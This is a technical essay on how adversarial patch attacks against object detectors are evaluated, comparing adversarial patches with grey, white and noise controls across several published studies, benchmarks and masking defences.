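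Taking the highest score in the frame without checking the box's location also has the same problem as the vase test, because a high-confidence box around the screen would count as a detection of the figure.

In the study's graphs of the physical scores, its two new patterns usually lowered the score more than a well-known pattern from 2019, and all the patterns tended to weaken with distance. But the curves had large spikes at some distances, which the researchers attribute to factors such as ambient light and losses in the camera. The results were uneven even with a fixed figure, a fixed screen and controlled lighting, so one recording at each distance is still weak evidence.

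The exact figures come from a digital test on INRIA's pedestrian photographs. The labels are the detector's own output, so the clean AP is 100%. The patterns were optimised against YOLOv2 and then tried on other detectors, including YOLOv5x, a large model from the 2020 YOLOv5 family, and the transformer-based DETR.

| Detector | AP, random noise | AP, one of the new patterns | Noise drop as a share of the new pattern's |
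|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.2% | 16.3% | 9% |
| DETR | 77.7% | 50.6% | 45% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4% | 77.8% | 52% |

The noise control hardly matters on YOLOv2, where the attack is very strong. On YOLOv5x, noise alone produces half of the 22-point drop, and without the control the whole drop would look like evidence that the pattern transfers to a new detector. The researchers also ran physical tests on the other detectors but say the results were "not good enough to be reported". Those results would have been useful, particularly alongside those for the noise screen.

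The laboratory setup makes the target less realistic. A cardboard figure turned by 45 degrees appears about 71% as wide, while a person who turns shows a shoulder and the side of the face. The cardboard figure also doesn't walk, and its shirt doesn't crease. A screen gives off its own light and avoids the colour errors of a printer. When the researchers moved on to real people, they again had trouble matching scenes. They warn that each frame with one pattern only approximately replicates the corresponding frame with the other, so the scores of two such frames cannot be compared directly.

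### Painted cars in a simulator

A simulator can render the same scene repeatedly and change only one surface. Lian and colleagues did this in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a video-game engine. The current version of their benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. For each attack in the main experiments they rendered 7,200 images, one for each combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations. They also rendered the same views with the object's normal surface and with random noise on it.

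This gives exact pairs, so if the detector finds a car in the clean image and misses it in the adversarial one, the new surface must be the reason. A tester can count new misses and recoveries image by image, which is impossible with the aerial footage. The 7,200 images are not independent trials, though, since they show only three objects at three locations.

For a painted car, noise on the bodywork controls for the loss of the car's normal appearance, rather than for occlusion as it does with a patch. The paint hides no part of the car, and the outline, wheels and windows stay where they were.

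The first version of *PADetBench* (2024) covers 20 attacks and gives recall for each detector and surface. The table below shows the average recall over all 48 detectors and the recall for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, and for YOLOv5.

| Car surface | Recall, average of 48 detectors | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.3% | 84.6% | 97.5% |
| 3D2Fool | 90.0% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
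| APPA | 86.0% | 59.3% | 97.4% |
| FCA | 85.3% | 59.5% | 97.7% |
| DTA | 84.1% | 49.3% | 97.4% |
| RPAU | 83.4% | 53.2% | 96.6% |
| Random noise | 82.2% | 47.9% | 97.9% |
| POOPatch | 75.9% | 41.7% | 97.4% |
| CAMOU | 73.4% | 33.7% | 98.5% |
| ACTIVE | 68.0% | 26.8% | 96.7% |

On average, random noise hid more cars than five of the eight attacks did. Some of those five were designed for other purposes. 3D2Fool, for instance, was made to mislead models that estimate distance, and APPA was made for aerial images. But FCA and DTA, which were designed as vehicle camouflage, also did worse than noise.

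The benchmark's attack success rate does not show this, because it is one minus the attacked score divided by the clean score. With the averages above, the rate is about 9% for FCA and about 13% for noise. Dividing by the noise score instead would make FCA's rate slightly negative and reduce ACTIVE's from 28% to 17%. Both calculations are valid, but dividing by the clean score measures how well a driver could hide a car by painting it, while dividing by the noise score measures how much the optimisation adds.

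The average also hides how much the detectors differ. Noise cut Faster R-CNN's recall by 37 points, nearly two thirds of the drop caused by the strongest attack, but slightly raised YOLOv5's recall. A noise result from one detector therefore can't replace running the control on another.

Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP because these attacks aim to make detectors miss objects, but recall does not count false boxes. YOLOv5's average precision on the noise-painted cars fell from 0.886 to 0.760, even though its recall did not fall. As in the ten-car example, the drop must have come from false boxes that ranked above correct ones.

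Noise is also only one way to remove a car's normal appearance. The benchmark limits how far the noise may alter the surface, and a different limit could change the result. A car repainted plain grey would be a useful second control, just as a grey square is useful alongside a noise square.

The attacks were weaker on pedestrians. Most success rates were below 20% and some were negative, which means the detector found more people when they wore the adversarial pattern. *PADetBench* suggests that an eye-catching pattern may make its wearer stand out. Because the scenes match exactly, the negative rates are easier to trust than they would be in unpaired footage, where better light could also explain the extra detections.

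The simulator allows all this control, but its images are less realistic than photographs. Many attacks did worse in the benchmark than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues attribute the gap to newer detectors and stricter conditions, but the simulator may also reproduce the patterns less faithfully than a printer and camera would. The clean recall of 94% shows that detectors trained on photographs can recognise rendered cars, but not that they react to a rendered pattern as they would to a real one.

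### Rendering only the patch

One compromise is to keep the photograph real and simulate only the patch. For *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues prepared 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs so that a program could add any patch and match its angle and brightness to the sign. They checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. Attack success on simpler, synthetic versions of the benchmark correlated poorly with success on these photographs, and the patch's lighting was among the most important factors. *REAP* keeps the exact pairing and a real street, but it still only estimates the patch's lighting, by adjusting brightness and contrast to suit the sign.

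## Grey and noise patches on people and aircraft

When a patch has to lie on the object it is meant to hide, it occludes part of that object even if the scenes are perfectly matched. The tester therefore also needs a control patch in the same place.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, optimised patches to hide people and used a program to scale each patch and paste it over the people in photographs from COCO. They repeated the test with a grey patch, a random-noise patch and a crop from a Georges Seurat painting, which contains people and umbrellas and looks similar to their best patch. The table shows AP for people on three of their eight detectors. R50-FPN is a version of Faster R-CNN, and the adversarial patch in every column is the one optimised against YOLOv2.

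| Patch on each person | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Random noise | 59.8% | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Seurat painting | 51.6% | 43.4% | 62.6% |
| Grey | 50.0% | 48.0% | 65.6% |
| Adversarial | 21.5% | 10.7% | 18.1% |

On R50-FPN, the grey patch alone caused a loss of 32.2 points, 53% of the 60.7 points lost under the adversarial patch. The share was 29% on YOLOv2 and 25% on YOLOv3. The optimised pattern clearly added to the loss on all three detectors, but without the grey patch for comparison, its effect on R50-FPN would have looked about twice as large.

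The control matters more when the attack is weak. A patch optimised against R50-C4, another version of Faster R-CNN, lowered YOLOv3's AP from 81.6% to 57.6%. Grey alone causes 16 points of that 24-point drop, which leaves about 8 points as evidence that the patch's pattern works on a detector it was not designed for.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether patches designed to hide one class would hide others, using the 20 classes of the Pascal VOC image dataset. They included the grey patch to rule out occlusion as the explanation. Their "person" patch lowered AP further than grey in all 20 classes. For aeroplanes, however, AP fell from 77.5% to 3.0% under grey and to 2.0% under the "person" patch, so occlusion accounted for nearly all of the loss. For television sets, AP fell from 75.4% to 61.8% under grey and to 12.4% under the "person" patch, so most of the loss came from the pattern.

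The patch optimised to hide horses was less effective than a grey patch in ten classes, including horses, where AP was 27.9% with the optimised patch and 22.7% with the grey one. The clean score was 84.5%, so without the grey patch for comparison, the optimised patch would have looked like a successful attack.

### Posters and shirts

For the physical test, Wu and colleagues printed ten posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations, at two distances and two heights. With the photographs taken without a poster, the total was 630. They sorted the results into three categories:

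- success, if the detector drew no box for the person
- partial success, if it drew a box covering less than half of the person
- failure, if it detected the person properly

These categories separate a complete miss from a badly placed box. But a small box around the poster and a small box around the person's legs both count as partial successes, even though only the first is a false detection on the patch. The AP calculation excluded boxes that did not overlap the person, so false detections elsewhere in the street could not lower AP.

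Three of the posters were controls: a white one, the Seurat painting, and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. The optimised posters lowered AP and raised success rates more than the controls did. The upside-down patch is a particularly close match for the upright one because it has the same colours, contrast, ink and paper. Its poor performance suggests that the detector responded to specific shapes in the pattern, not to busy textures in general. If it had worked well, the result would have been harder to interpret, because an adversarial pattern might keep some of its effect when inverted.

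FCOS, a detector that scores how close each pixel is to an object's centre, was unexpectedly the most vulnerable to the adversarial posters. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because a poster covers the person's centre. The control posters also covered the centre but did not fool FCOS, so covering the centre cannot explain this vulnerability on its own.

They then printed patterns on shirts and took another 360 photographs, including some of the person without an adversarial shirt. An adversarial shirt covers little more of the person than ordinary clothing does, so the photographs without one control for most of the occlusion. Those photographs don't control for unusual clothing, which would require a shirt with an equally loud but unoptimised print. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2. The attack had a more pronounced effect on AP, because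 the detector often drew several fragmented boxes on people it did detect.

### Noise on aircraft

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, used random noise as their control. They pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and aerial images and ran YOLOv2 on the results. The test set had 850 images. The labels were the detector's own output on the unpatched images, so the clean AP is 100%.

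The tests used five layouts: a large patch on the aircraft, a small patch on it, a large patch beside it, a small patch in duller colours, and two smaller patches. The large patch was a fifth as wide and as tall as the aircraft's bounding box, so it covered 4% of the box's area. The small patch was a tenth as wide and as tall, so it covered 1%.

| Layout | AP, noise patch | AP, adversarial patch | Difference |
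|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% | 46.7 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56.2 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% | 15.7 |

The duller patch had a much smaller effect than the small colourful one, and two patches together were no better than a single patch of similar total area.

Adhikari and colleagues point out that the small patch gains more over noise than the large patch does. This is true in percentage points, but the large noise patch left only 52.3 points to remove. The adversarial pattern removed 89% of the points left after the noise patch in the large layout and 60% in the small one. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern matters, because covering explains little of its effect, but its pattern is not necessarily stronger.

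They also looked at recall at the confidence threshold that gives 80% precision. The large adversarial patch reduced this recall to 0%. For the other patches, the AP figures limit the possible recall. If recall at 80% precision is R, then AP, the area under the interpolated precision-recall curve, is between 0.8 × R and R + 0.8 × (1 − R). Large noise patches gave an AP of 52.3%, so recall with them was at most 65%. For the small layout, recall was at least 70% with noise and at most 47% with the adversarial patch.

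A recall of 0% at that precision means that no threshold gave 80% precision. The detector might still have found some aircraft, along with many false alarms. An operator would also usually choose the threshold before anyone put out a patch. Adhikari and colleagues give an example at a fixed threshold of 0.4. Jets with noise patches had confidences from 0.45 to 0.78, except for one that the detector missed at 0.23. With adversarial patches, the detector missed every jet, scoring one at 0.14 and the others between 0.01 and 0.04.

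The noise patch beside the aircraft is a useful control. It lowered AP by only 1 point, while a noise patch of the same size on the aircraft lowered it by 47.7 points. The large drop therefore depended on the patch's position, not just its presence in the scene. But this does not show whether YOLOv2 missed the aircraft because the patch hid part of it or because the noise disrupted the texture of the fuselage. A grey patch in the same position on the aircraft would have helped to separate these two explanations.

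### Grey squares that cost nothing

Covering part of an object does not always lower the score. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) pasted patches onto people in INRIA's photographs and ran the smallest YOLOv7 model on the results. Their controls were eleven single-shade patches, ranging from black to white in equal steps.

| Patches | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
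|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Eleven flat greys | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| 375 optimised patches | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

The spread across the eleven shades is larger than the 0.01 gain, so the gain is no real evidence that grey helps. Bayer and colleagues conclude that the grey patches did not cover anything important.

This is surprising given the size of the patches. Each was 0.75 times as long as the longer side of the person's box, so a square patch would be wider than most standing people. The labels may partly explain the result. Bayer and colleagues started from YOLOv7's own detections and removed the boxes around heavily obscured people. If the detector finds those people again, the scoring program counts them as false positives. A grey square on someone in front could hide an unlabelled person behind them, and the removed false positive would partly offset the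 effect of misses on the score. Reporting recall as well would show whether this happened.

Even if the result is right, it applies to one detector and one set of photographs. Grey patches lowered performance by between 15.6 and 32.8 points on the eight detectors that Wu and colleagues tested.

### Choosing the control

A flat grey square is the simplest way to test the effect of covering part of an object, because it adds little besides four edges and an unusual blank area. The exact shade often matters little. When Wu and colleagues searched for the single colour that most disrupted YOLOv2, AP under that colour stayed within 2.3 points of AP under grey on every detector. The vase test suggested that white is riskier with a real camera, since white paper increased detections at close range.

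In the tests by Wu and colleagues, grey patches lowered AP by 4.0 to 9.8 points more than noise patches did on all eight detectors, although the fine, high-contrast texture of noise might be expected to do more damage. Shrinking the patch to fit a person may have blurred some of the noise, but that would not explain why it did less harm than plain grey. On R50-FPN, covering appears to account for 37% of the adversarial patch's total effect when the control is noise and 53% when it is grey. If a tester can run only one control for occlusion, grey is the better choice.

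An ordinary picture used as a control patch tests whether any eye-catching image would work. The Seurat crop lowered AP more than grey did on all four YOLO detectors but less than grey did on all four versions of Faster R-CNN. If the picture contains people, the detector may box them and add false positives. A picture of something outside the scored class would avoid this.

The control patch must be the same size as the adversarial patch. Comparing Adhikari and colleagues' large adversarial patch with their small noise patch would have given a difference of 88.4 points instead of 46.7. The noise patch beside the aircraft shows that position matters just as much.

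In a physical test, the control should also use the same paper or fabric, printer and camera as the adversarial patch. Glossy paper can reflect a lamp, and a stiff board stays flat where a sheet of paper bends, so the material could change the result whatever the pattern. Wu and colleagues found that patches lost some of their effect in the physical world. To find out why, they laid small paper patches over printed photographs and photographed the result. These patches worked only slightly better than the posters, so they mainly blamed camera processing, pixelation and compression. A grey square pasted in by computer goes through none of these steps, so it is not a fair control for a printed patch.

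### Baselines in two papers from 2026

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* introduces the TriPatch attack. Its digital tests compare TriPatch with five rival attacks and with the detector's output on clean images, which is defined as 100% mAP. In the physical test, volunteers wore a 24-centimetre printed patch at three distances and three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. The baseline was a person wearing no patch. The main text reports no tests of a grey, white or noise patch.

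A weak rival attack can serve as a rough substitute for a grey square. On YOLOv9, a rival called UPC reduced mAP to 57.63%, while TriPatch reduced it to 6.95%. If the two patches covered the same area, and UPC's pattern did not make people easier to detect, occlusion accounted for at most 42 of the 93 points lost under TriPatch, and TriPatch's pattern for at least 51. But Zheng and colleagues list UPC as a dog-shaped patch, so the areas may well differ. A grey square would give a more reliable estimate.

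*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that puts four small squares of plain colour on each aircraft and searches for the colours and positions that best hide it. The paper compares this attack with more baselines: clean images, random noise, noise confined to the regions where the detector is most sensitive (the "key regions"), and three rival attacks. The success rates below are for 407 aircraft in overhead images.

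| Condition | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.47% | 3.93% |
| Noise | 2.95% | 11.30% |
| Noise in key regions | 2.70% | 5.41% |
| Coloured squares, free search | 70.76% | 95.09% |
| Coloured squares, key regions | 79.61% | 88.21% |

The clean rates are low, and the noise rows make it unlikely that just any disturbance would hide most of the aircraft.

Noise is still an imperfect control for squares that have no texture. A closer control would use four plain squares with random colours and positions. To separate the effect of colour from that of position, a tester could also put grey squares in the positions the search chose. The search may work partly by finding the places where covering the object most reduces detection, so some of the effect may be due to well-placed occlusion.

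A second test by Guo and colleagues, using only twin-engine jets, shows how much the position of noise can matter. On Faster R-CNN, noise had a success rate of 6.54% in each aircraft's own key regions, 13.73% when placed without guidance from key regions, and 19.28% in regions that were sensitive across many of the jets. The rate on clean images was 4.90%.

The physical test compared YOLOv5u's detections of four alloy model aircraft before and after coloured paper was stuck onto them. The baseline was the aircraft without paper, so the noise results apply only to the digital test.

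### What a masking defence can recover

Occlusion also matters when judging defences. Several defences find the patch in an image, fill that area with a plain colour and then run the detector. This can remove the adversarial pattern, but the part of the person behind the patch stays hidden.

If a defence found every adversarial patch in the R50-FPN test exactly and filled it with the grey that Wu and colleagues used, the images would be identical to those with the grey patch, so AP would be 50.0%. Measured against the clean score of 82.2%, the defence would have recovered only 47% of the loss despite making no mistakes.

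The recovered share should therefore be calculated as:

recovered share = (defended score − attacked score) ÷ (blank-patch score − attacked score)

By this measure the perfect masking defence gets 100%. The blank patch should have the colour that the defence uses as its fill.

*Segment and Complete* (2022) reports that its masking defence raised mAP under attack on COCO by 30.6 points, to 45.0%, compared with a clean score of 49.0%. The remaining 4-point gap could come from the patches covering objects, from errors in finding the patches, or from both. Running the detector with black squares in place of the patches would show how much of the gap was recoverable.

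The benchmark of patch defences by Zheng and colleagues allows a rough check. The clean AP for people averaged 92.70% across eleven detectors. In the detailed results for five attacks, the defence PAD achieved the highest AP, 84.59%, against patches that look like a dog. Against an older attack, AdvPatch, the best defence reached 74.36%.

None of these defences returned the score to its clean level, which is to be expected if the patches hide useful parts of people. The 84.59% result suggests that covering those parts lowered the score by at most about 8 points, assuming that the patches were of similar size and that what PAD left in their place harmed detection at least as much as a plain black fill would. Covering would then explain less than half of the 18-point shortfall against AdvPatch. The rest presumably comes from patches the defence did not fully find or from parts of people it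 masked by mistake. The clean score is therefore too strict a reference, but using a blank-patch score instead would not remove the whole gap.

Defences can also use inpainting, which tries to reconstruct the hidden area from the surrounding pixels. Zheng and colleagues found that black filling worked better than grey, that inpainting helped some defences and not others, and that the choice of fill had little effect overall. The defence paper *PAD* (2024) compares black filling with one inpainting method on five detectors and nine patches, and black gave the higher score in 38 of the 45 cases. Inpainting can plausibly continue the background or clothing, but these results give little reason to think that it recovers the features a detector needs. A blank-patch score is therefore still a reasonable reference for these defences, although a good reconstruction could exceed it.

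The clean score is the right reference when the patch does not cover an object. Zheng and colleagues also tested patches designed to make a detector report a person in an image with nobody in it. Two defences, PAD and NutNet, reduced the AP for these false people to 0.0% on all six detectors. Masking could not hide a real person in these images. The result does not prove that covering people caused the gap in the other tests, because masking too much would not lower a defence's score in an empty scene either.

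*AntiStyler* (2026) chose its test images by comparing the detector's output on each attacked image with and without a black mask over the patch. It excluded images where the patch had caused only partial occlusion. This avoids blaming a defence for failing to remove an adversarial effect that was never there. But the patch may still have hidden the object in the excluded images, so the scores on the remaining images do not show how often a person wearing the patch would escape detection.

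## A patch in the corner of the image: removing occlusion and discarding boxes on the patch

Moving a patch off the object it is meant to hide avoids most of the effect of occlusion, as Adhikari and colleagues' noise patch beside the aircraft showed. But the detector may still predict boxes on a patch in an empty corner, and one of the earliest attacks of this kind was designed to make it do so.

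### A patch designed to attract a box

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, added a small square to the top left corner of every test photograph in Pascal VOC 2007. To make the square, they replaced the labels in each training photograph with a single label, a box around the square with a class they chose. They then adjusted the square's pixels to bring the detector's output closer to that label. If this worked perfectly, the detector would report an object of that class, such as a television, in the corner and nothing else.

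Liu and colleagues' "tv" patch, 20 pixels on each side, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10% to 0.98%. They did not test a blank or random patch, and did not discard boxes on the patch before scoring. Occlusion can explain little of the drop, because the patch covers only about 0.2% of a 500-by-375-pixel photograph.

False boxes could explain more, because they can far outnumber the real objects of a class. If 100 photographs contain ten bikes in total, and the detector finds all ten but also draws a highly confident "bike" box on the patch in every photograph, AP for bikes is 10/110, or 0.09.

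The results for individual classes help to separate the two kinds of error, because a false "tv" box counts only against televisions.

| Class | AP, no patch | AP, "tv" patch | AP, "bike" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 74.80% | 0.02% | 25.66% |
| Bike | 80.20% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Person | 78.60% | 9.09% | 23.02% |
| Television | 73.70% | 0.00% | 32.16% |
| All 20 classes, as printed | 75.10% | 0.98% | 25.14% |

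With the "tv" patch, AP for aeroplanes fell almost to zero. The "tv" boxes in the corner could not have caused that, so the detector must have missed the aeroplanes, drawn inaccurate boxes around them or drawn false "aeroplane" boxes.

The score of 9.09% for people, which also appears for dogs and sofas, is one eleventh. The 2007 Pascal scoring averages precision at eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 100%, so a class gets this score if the detector's most confident box is correct but the detector finds fewer than 10% of the objects. The "tv" patch therefore probably did suppress most detections of people.

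The pattern was different for the "bike" patch, which reduced AP to 0.03% for bikes but left every other class between 8.68% and 41.09%. False "bike" boxes across the test set would produce this kind of extra loss for bikes. Liu and colleagues report that the detector gave this patch the intended class but could not locate it accurately, so some of the false boxes did not fit the patch. Moving the patch to random positions changed mAP only from 25.14% to 25.51%, which is further evidence that covering objects mattered little.

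Some of the printed averages are wrong, though the errors are too small to change the finding. The results for the 20 classes average 1.44% for the "tv" patch, not 0.98%. For a patch with no chosen class, tested on YOLO, the class results average 3.4%, but the table gives an mAP of 0.00%. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still lists that result as a fall from 65.70% to 0.00%.

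### Pixel values that no image can hold

A bigger problem, which Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, was that DPatch never limited its pixels to the valid range of colour values. Each colour value in a digital image lies between a minimum and a maximum, often written as 0 and 1. Without that limit, the optimisation could produce values such as 5 or −3, which a program can feed to a detector but nobody can print or show on a screen.

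Lee and Kolter rebuilt DPatch to attack YOLOv3, using COCO photographs at 416 by 416 pixels. They tested it with and without clipping, which resets any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. They compared it with their own patch, which they optimised to maximise the detector's error on the real objects. The table gives mAP at three confidence thresholds.

| Patch | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
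|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 50.3% | 40.9% |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21% | 7.23% | 4.88% |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6% | 34.7% | 26.8% |
| Lee and Kolter's, unclipped | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Lee and Kolter's, clipped | 13.8% | 10.4% | 7.2% |

At the lowest threshold, DPatch lowered mAP by 46.2 points without clipping and by 15.8 points with it. The two tests also differed in how the patches were applied. The unclipped patches were always 120 pixels wide and in the top left corner, while the clipped ones were between 80 and 120 pixels wide and appeared at random positions, with varying rotation and brightness. The clipped patches could therefore overlap objects, which can lower AP whatever the pattern. The harder conditions may also have made the pattern less effective.

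Lee and Kolter say the clipped DPatch was only marginally better than a random image, but they give no score for the random image. If they are right, most of the 15.8 points came from covering objects or from the mere presence of a strange square.

They also found that the detector often boxed DPatch with high confidence and still detected everything else. They suspect that the training label causes this. YOLOv3 divides an image into a grid, and the patch's single label belongs to one cell. Once the detector recognises the patch, its output is already close to the target, so suppressing real objects in other cells moves it only slightly closer.

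Lee and Kolter's own clipped patch lowered mAP by 41.6 points, but it is unclear how much of that drop was due to suppression, because the patch could also cover objects and attracted most of the detector's candidate boxes.

They conclude that their attack takes YOLOv3 from 55.4% to a single-digit mAP, but those two scores come from different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.001, the clean score is 55.4% and the clipped patch lowers it to 13.8%. At 0.5, the clean score is 40.9% and the patch lowers it to 7.2%, its only single-digit result in the table. Raising the threshold alone lowers the clean score by 14.5 points, nearly as much as the clipped DPatch does, so comparing scores across thresholds can be badly misleading.

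Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam, with YOLOv3 running on the video. The patch suppressed detections of objects it did not touch, although it had less influence on distant objects and failed against sufficiently confident detections. They give examples but no success rate or result for a blank sheet of paper.

### An image filter and a removal rule

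Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2020; first version 2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, dealt with covering and false boxes separately. They optimised patches to make a YOLO detector blind to one class of object at a time, and applied two rules before computing AP:

- For each class, they kept only the images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. For "person", this left 1,286 of 2,097 images.
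- They removed false positives at the patch, so that boxes drawn on it would not lower the score.

The experiments compared the adversarial patch with a white patch, a noise patch and an ordinary object pasted into the image. In the test below, a separate adversarial patch was optimised for each image.

| Added to the image | AP | Change from clean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.04% | – |
| White patch | 76.33% | +0.29 |
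| Noise patch | 76.20% | +0.16 |
| Ordinary object | 75.93% | −0.11 |
| Adversarial patch | 55.42% | −20.62 |

The clean score already includes the detector's usual errors on these images, so those errors do not explain the drop. The patch covered no object of the scored class, so it could not have hidden one, and the removal rule discarded false boxes on the patch. None of the controls lowered the score noticeably, as at least one should have if any bright square, busy texture or out-of-place object could disturb the detector this much. The remaining explanation is that the optimised pattern affected detections elsewhere in the image. The adversarial score is 20.9 points below the white patch's, 20.8 below the noise patch's and 20.5 below the ordinary object's, so the choice of control hardly matters.

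A pattern can affect detections far from it because YOLO processes the whole image in one pass and bases each prediction on a wide area, called the receptive field. This context is normally useful because a road, for example, makes a car more likely. Saha and colleagues also tested a detector with a small receptive field, whose predictions depend only on nearby pixels. Its score was 59.55% without the patch and 59.57% with it.

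This result supports the idea that the patch works through the surroundings. It also shows that the scoring procedure doesn't produce a drop in score every time an adversarial patch is in the image. But the short-range detector's clean score was about 16 points below the ordinary detector's, so ignoring the surroundings as a defence would substantially reduce performance on clean images.

Optimising a patch for each image gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because a printed patch has to work in scenes its maker has not seen. Saha and colleagues therefore also tested a universal patch, meant to work on many images, on images they had not used to design it. It lowered the score from 76.85% to 56.24%, again a drop of 20.6 points, so the effect does not depend on fitting the pattern to one photograph.

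### What the filter changes

A white patch of the same size and position controls for occlusion because it covers the same pixels as the adversarial one. Without the filter, however, the extra loss from the adversarial patch could still come entirely from objects partly under it, as in tests of patches worn on the chest. With the filter, Saha and colleagues can say that the pattern affects objects it does not touch.

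The filter also removes 811 of the "person" images, or 39%. The remaining images probably show fewer and smaller people, because a crowd or a person who fills the frame is more likely to overlap the patch than a single small figure in the distance. The comparison between patches is still fair if every patch is tested on the same remaining images. But the drop could be larger or smaller for people close to the camera, who give the detector more visual information but may also appear nearer the patch.

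The filter also leaves each class with its own set of images. A photograph with a cat under the patch and a dog away from it counts for dogs but not for cats. An average over classes combines results from different photographs, so it is not comparable with an mAP from a full test set, such as the 75.10% clean score in the DPatch test. Moving or enlarging the patch also changes the sets. To compare two positions, a tester should keep only the images that pass the filter for both.

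### Boxes that escape the removal rule

Saha and colleagues do not state how much a box must overlap the patch before they discard the box. This matters because false boxes do not always fit the patch, as the "bike" DPatch showed. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found that false boxes extended outside the patch in two collections of overhead images but stayed close to it in a third.

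*APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, attributes a box to the patch if their IoU is at least 0.10. Suppose the patch is 100 by 100 pixels. A rule with this threshold would remove a 300-by-300 box around the patch, which has an IoU of 0.11. It would keep a 320-by-320 box around the patch, with an IoU just under 0.10, and a 30-by-30 box inside it, with an IoU of 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule would keep any box with more than twice the patch's area.

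Boxes on the patch that are not discarded stay in the ranking as false positives and can lower AP, which makes the patch seem better at suppressing real objects than it is. The control patches may not reveal this problem, because they were not designed to disturb the detector and probably attract fewer boxes.

After the image filter, no object of the scored class overlaps the patch, so a tester could apply a stricter rule and remove every unmatched box of that class that touches the patch at all. Correct boxes would remain because they match a label. The rule would still leave false boxes elsewhere in the image, including fragmented boxes like those Cao and colleagues found.

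Boxes on the patch that escaped removal probably explain little of the 20.6-point drop, because Saha and colleagues wanted the detector to stop reporting the chosen class, whereas Liu and colleagues optimised DPatch to attract boxes of that class. But Saha and colleagues give AP only after removal, so this can't be checked directly.

If the adversarial score without removal were 54%, boxes on the patch would have lowered the score by only 1.4 points, and the exact threshold would hardly matter. If it were 30%, they would have lowered the score by 25.4 points, and even if the rule missed only a small share of them, those boxes could account for several points of the remaining drop.

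Testers should apply the same rule to the clean images, because a detector may draw a false box in a corner with no patch. Removing such boxes only from patched images would raise their scores slightly. That could explain why the white patch scored 0.29 points above the clean images, though a difference this small may also be due to chance.

### Lower confidence without a miss

Saha and colleagues do not report recall either, so we don't know how many objects the detector lost. A distant patch could lower AP without causing a miss, by reducing the detector's confidence in correct boxes below its confidence in existing false ones. If confidence in ten correct "person" boxes falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while ten false ones stay at 0.6, AP drops from 1.0 to 0.5, but an operator with a threshold of 0.4 still sees all ten people.

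*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) avoids this ambiguity by fixing a confidence threshold high enough to keep precision above 99%. To succeed, an attack must keep both real faces and the patch below that threshold. A box on the patch therefore counts against the attack, whereas Saha and colleagues discard such boxes and Liu and colleagues try to produce them. The right treatment depends on the attacker's aim.

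The face-detection paper also replaces AP with the area under a curve that plots an F-score, a combination of precision and recall, against the confidence threshold. Unlike AP, this area shrinks when a patch lowers the confidence of every correct box equally. If there are no false boxes and the confidence of every correct box falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the area also falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

Some later work still relies on mAP alone for patches of this kind. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), which tested printed patches indoors, treats a lower mAP as better suppression by its "global" patch, although false boxes on the patch could also lower mAP. For its "local" patch, the paper measures the detector's confidence in the targeted object, which a false box elsewhere does not change. Recording that confidence for each object in the scene would have measured the global patch's effect more clearly too.

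## Photographs of patches in public places: counting the boxes drawn on the patch

*APRICOT*, the 2019 collection of photographs of printed patches, counts only the boxes drawn on the patch. A tester who discards these boxes cannot tell how often the patch makes a detector report something that isn't there.

To build it, Braunegg and colleagues made 60 patches, each designed to make a detector report one of ten kinds of object: an apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant or suitcase. For each kind of object, they optimised one round patch and one square patch against each of three detectors trained on COCO (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet).

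Twenty volunteers photographed printed patches, each 10 inches across, with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer received three patches at random and took them to at least five public places, varying the distance, angle and setting. They took 1,011 photographs, between 10 and 42 of each patch. The patch usually fills about 2% of the image, and the card is bent in about a quarter of the photographs.

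### No matching scenes

Every photograph contains exactly one adversarial patch. The collection has no photographs of the same scenes without the patch to serve as a clean baseline, and none with a grey, white or noise patch to serve as a control. Nobody can therefore use it to measure how far a patch lowers mAP.

According to the paper, mAP is also hard to use because the photographs have no labels for ordinary COCO objects. However, the version released by MITRE, the organisation behind the dataset, includes a separate file of them. The *Scenarios* documentation page for Armory, software that tests models against attacks, reports that Faster R-CNN has an mAP of 8.76% for ordinary objects in the test photographs.

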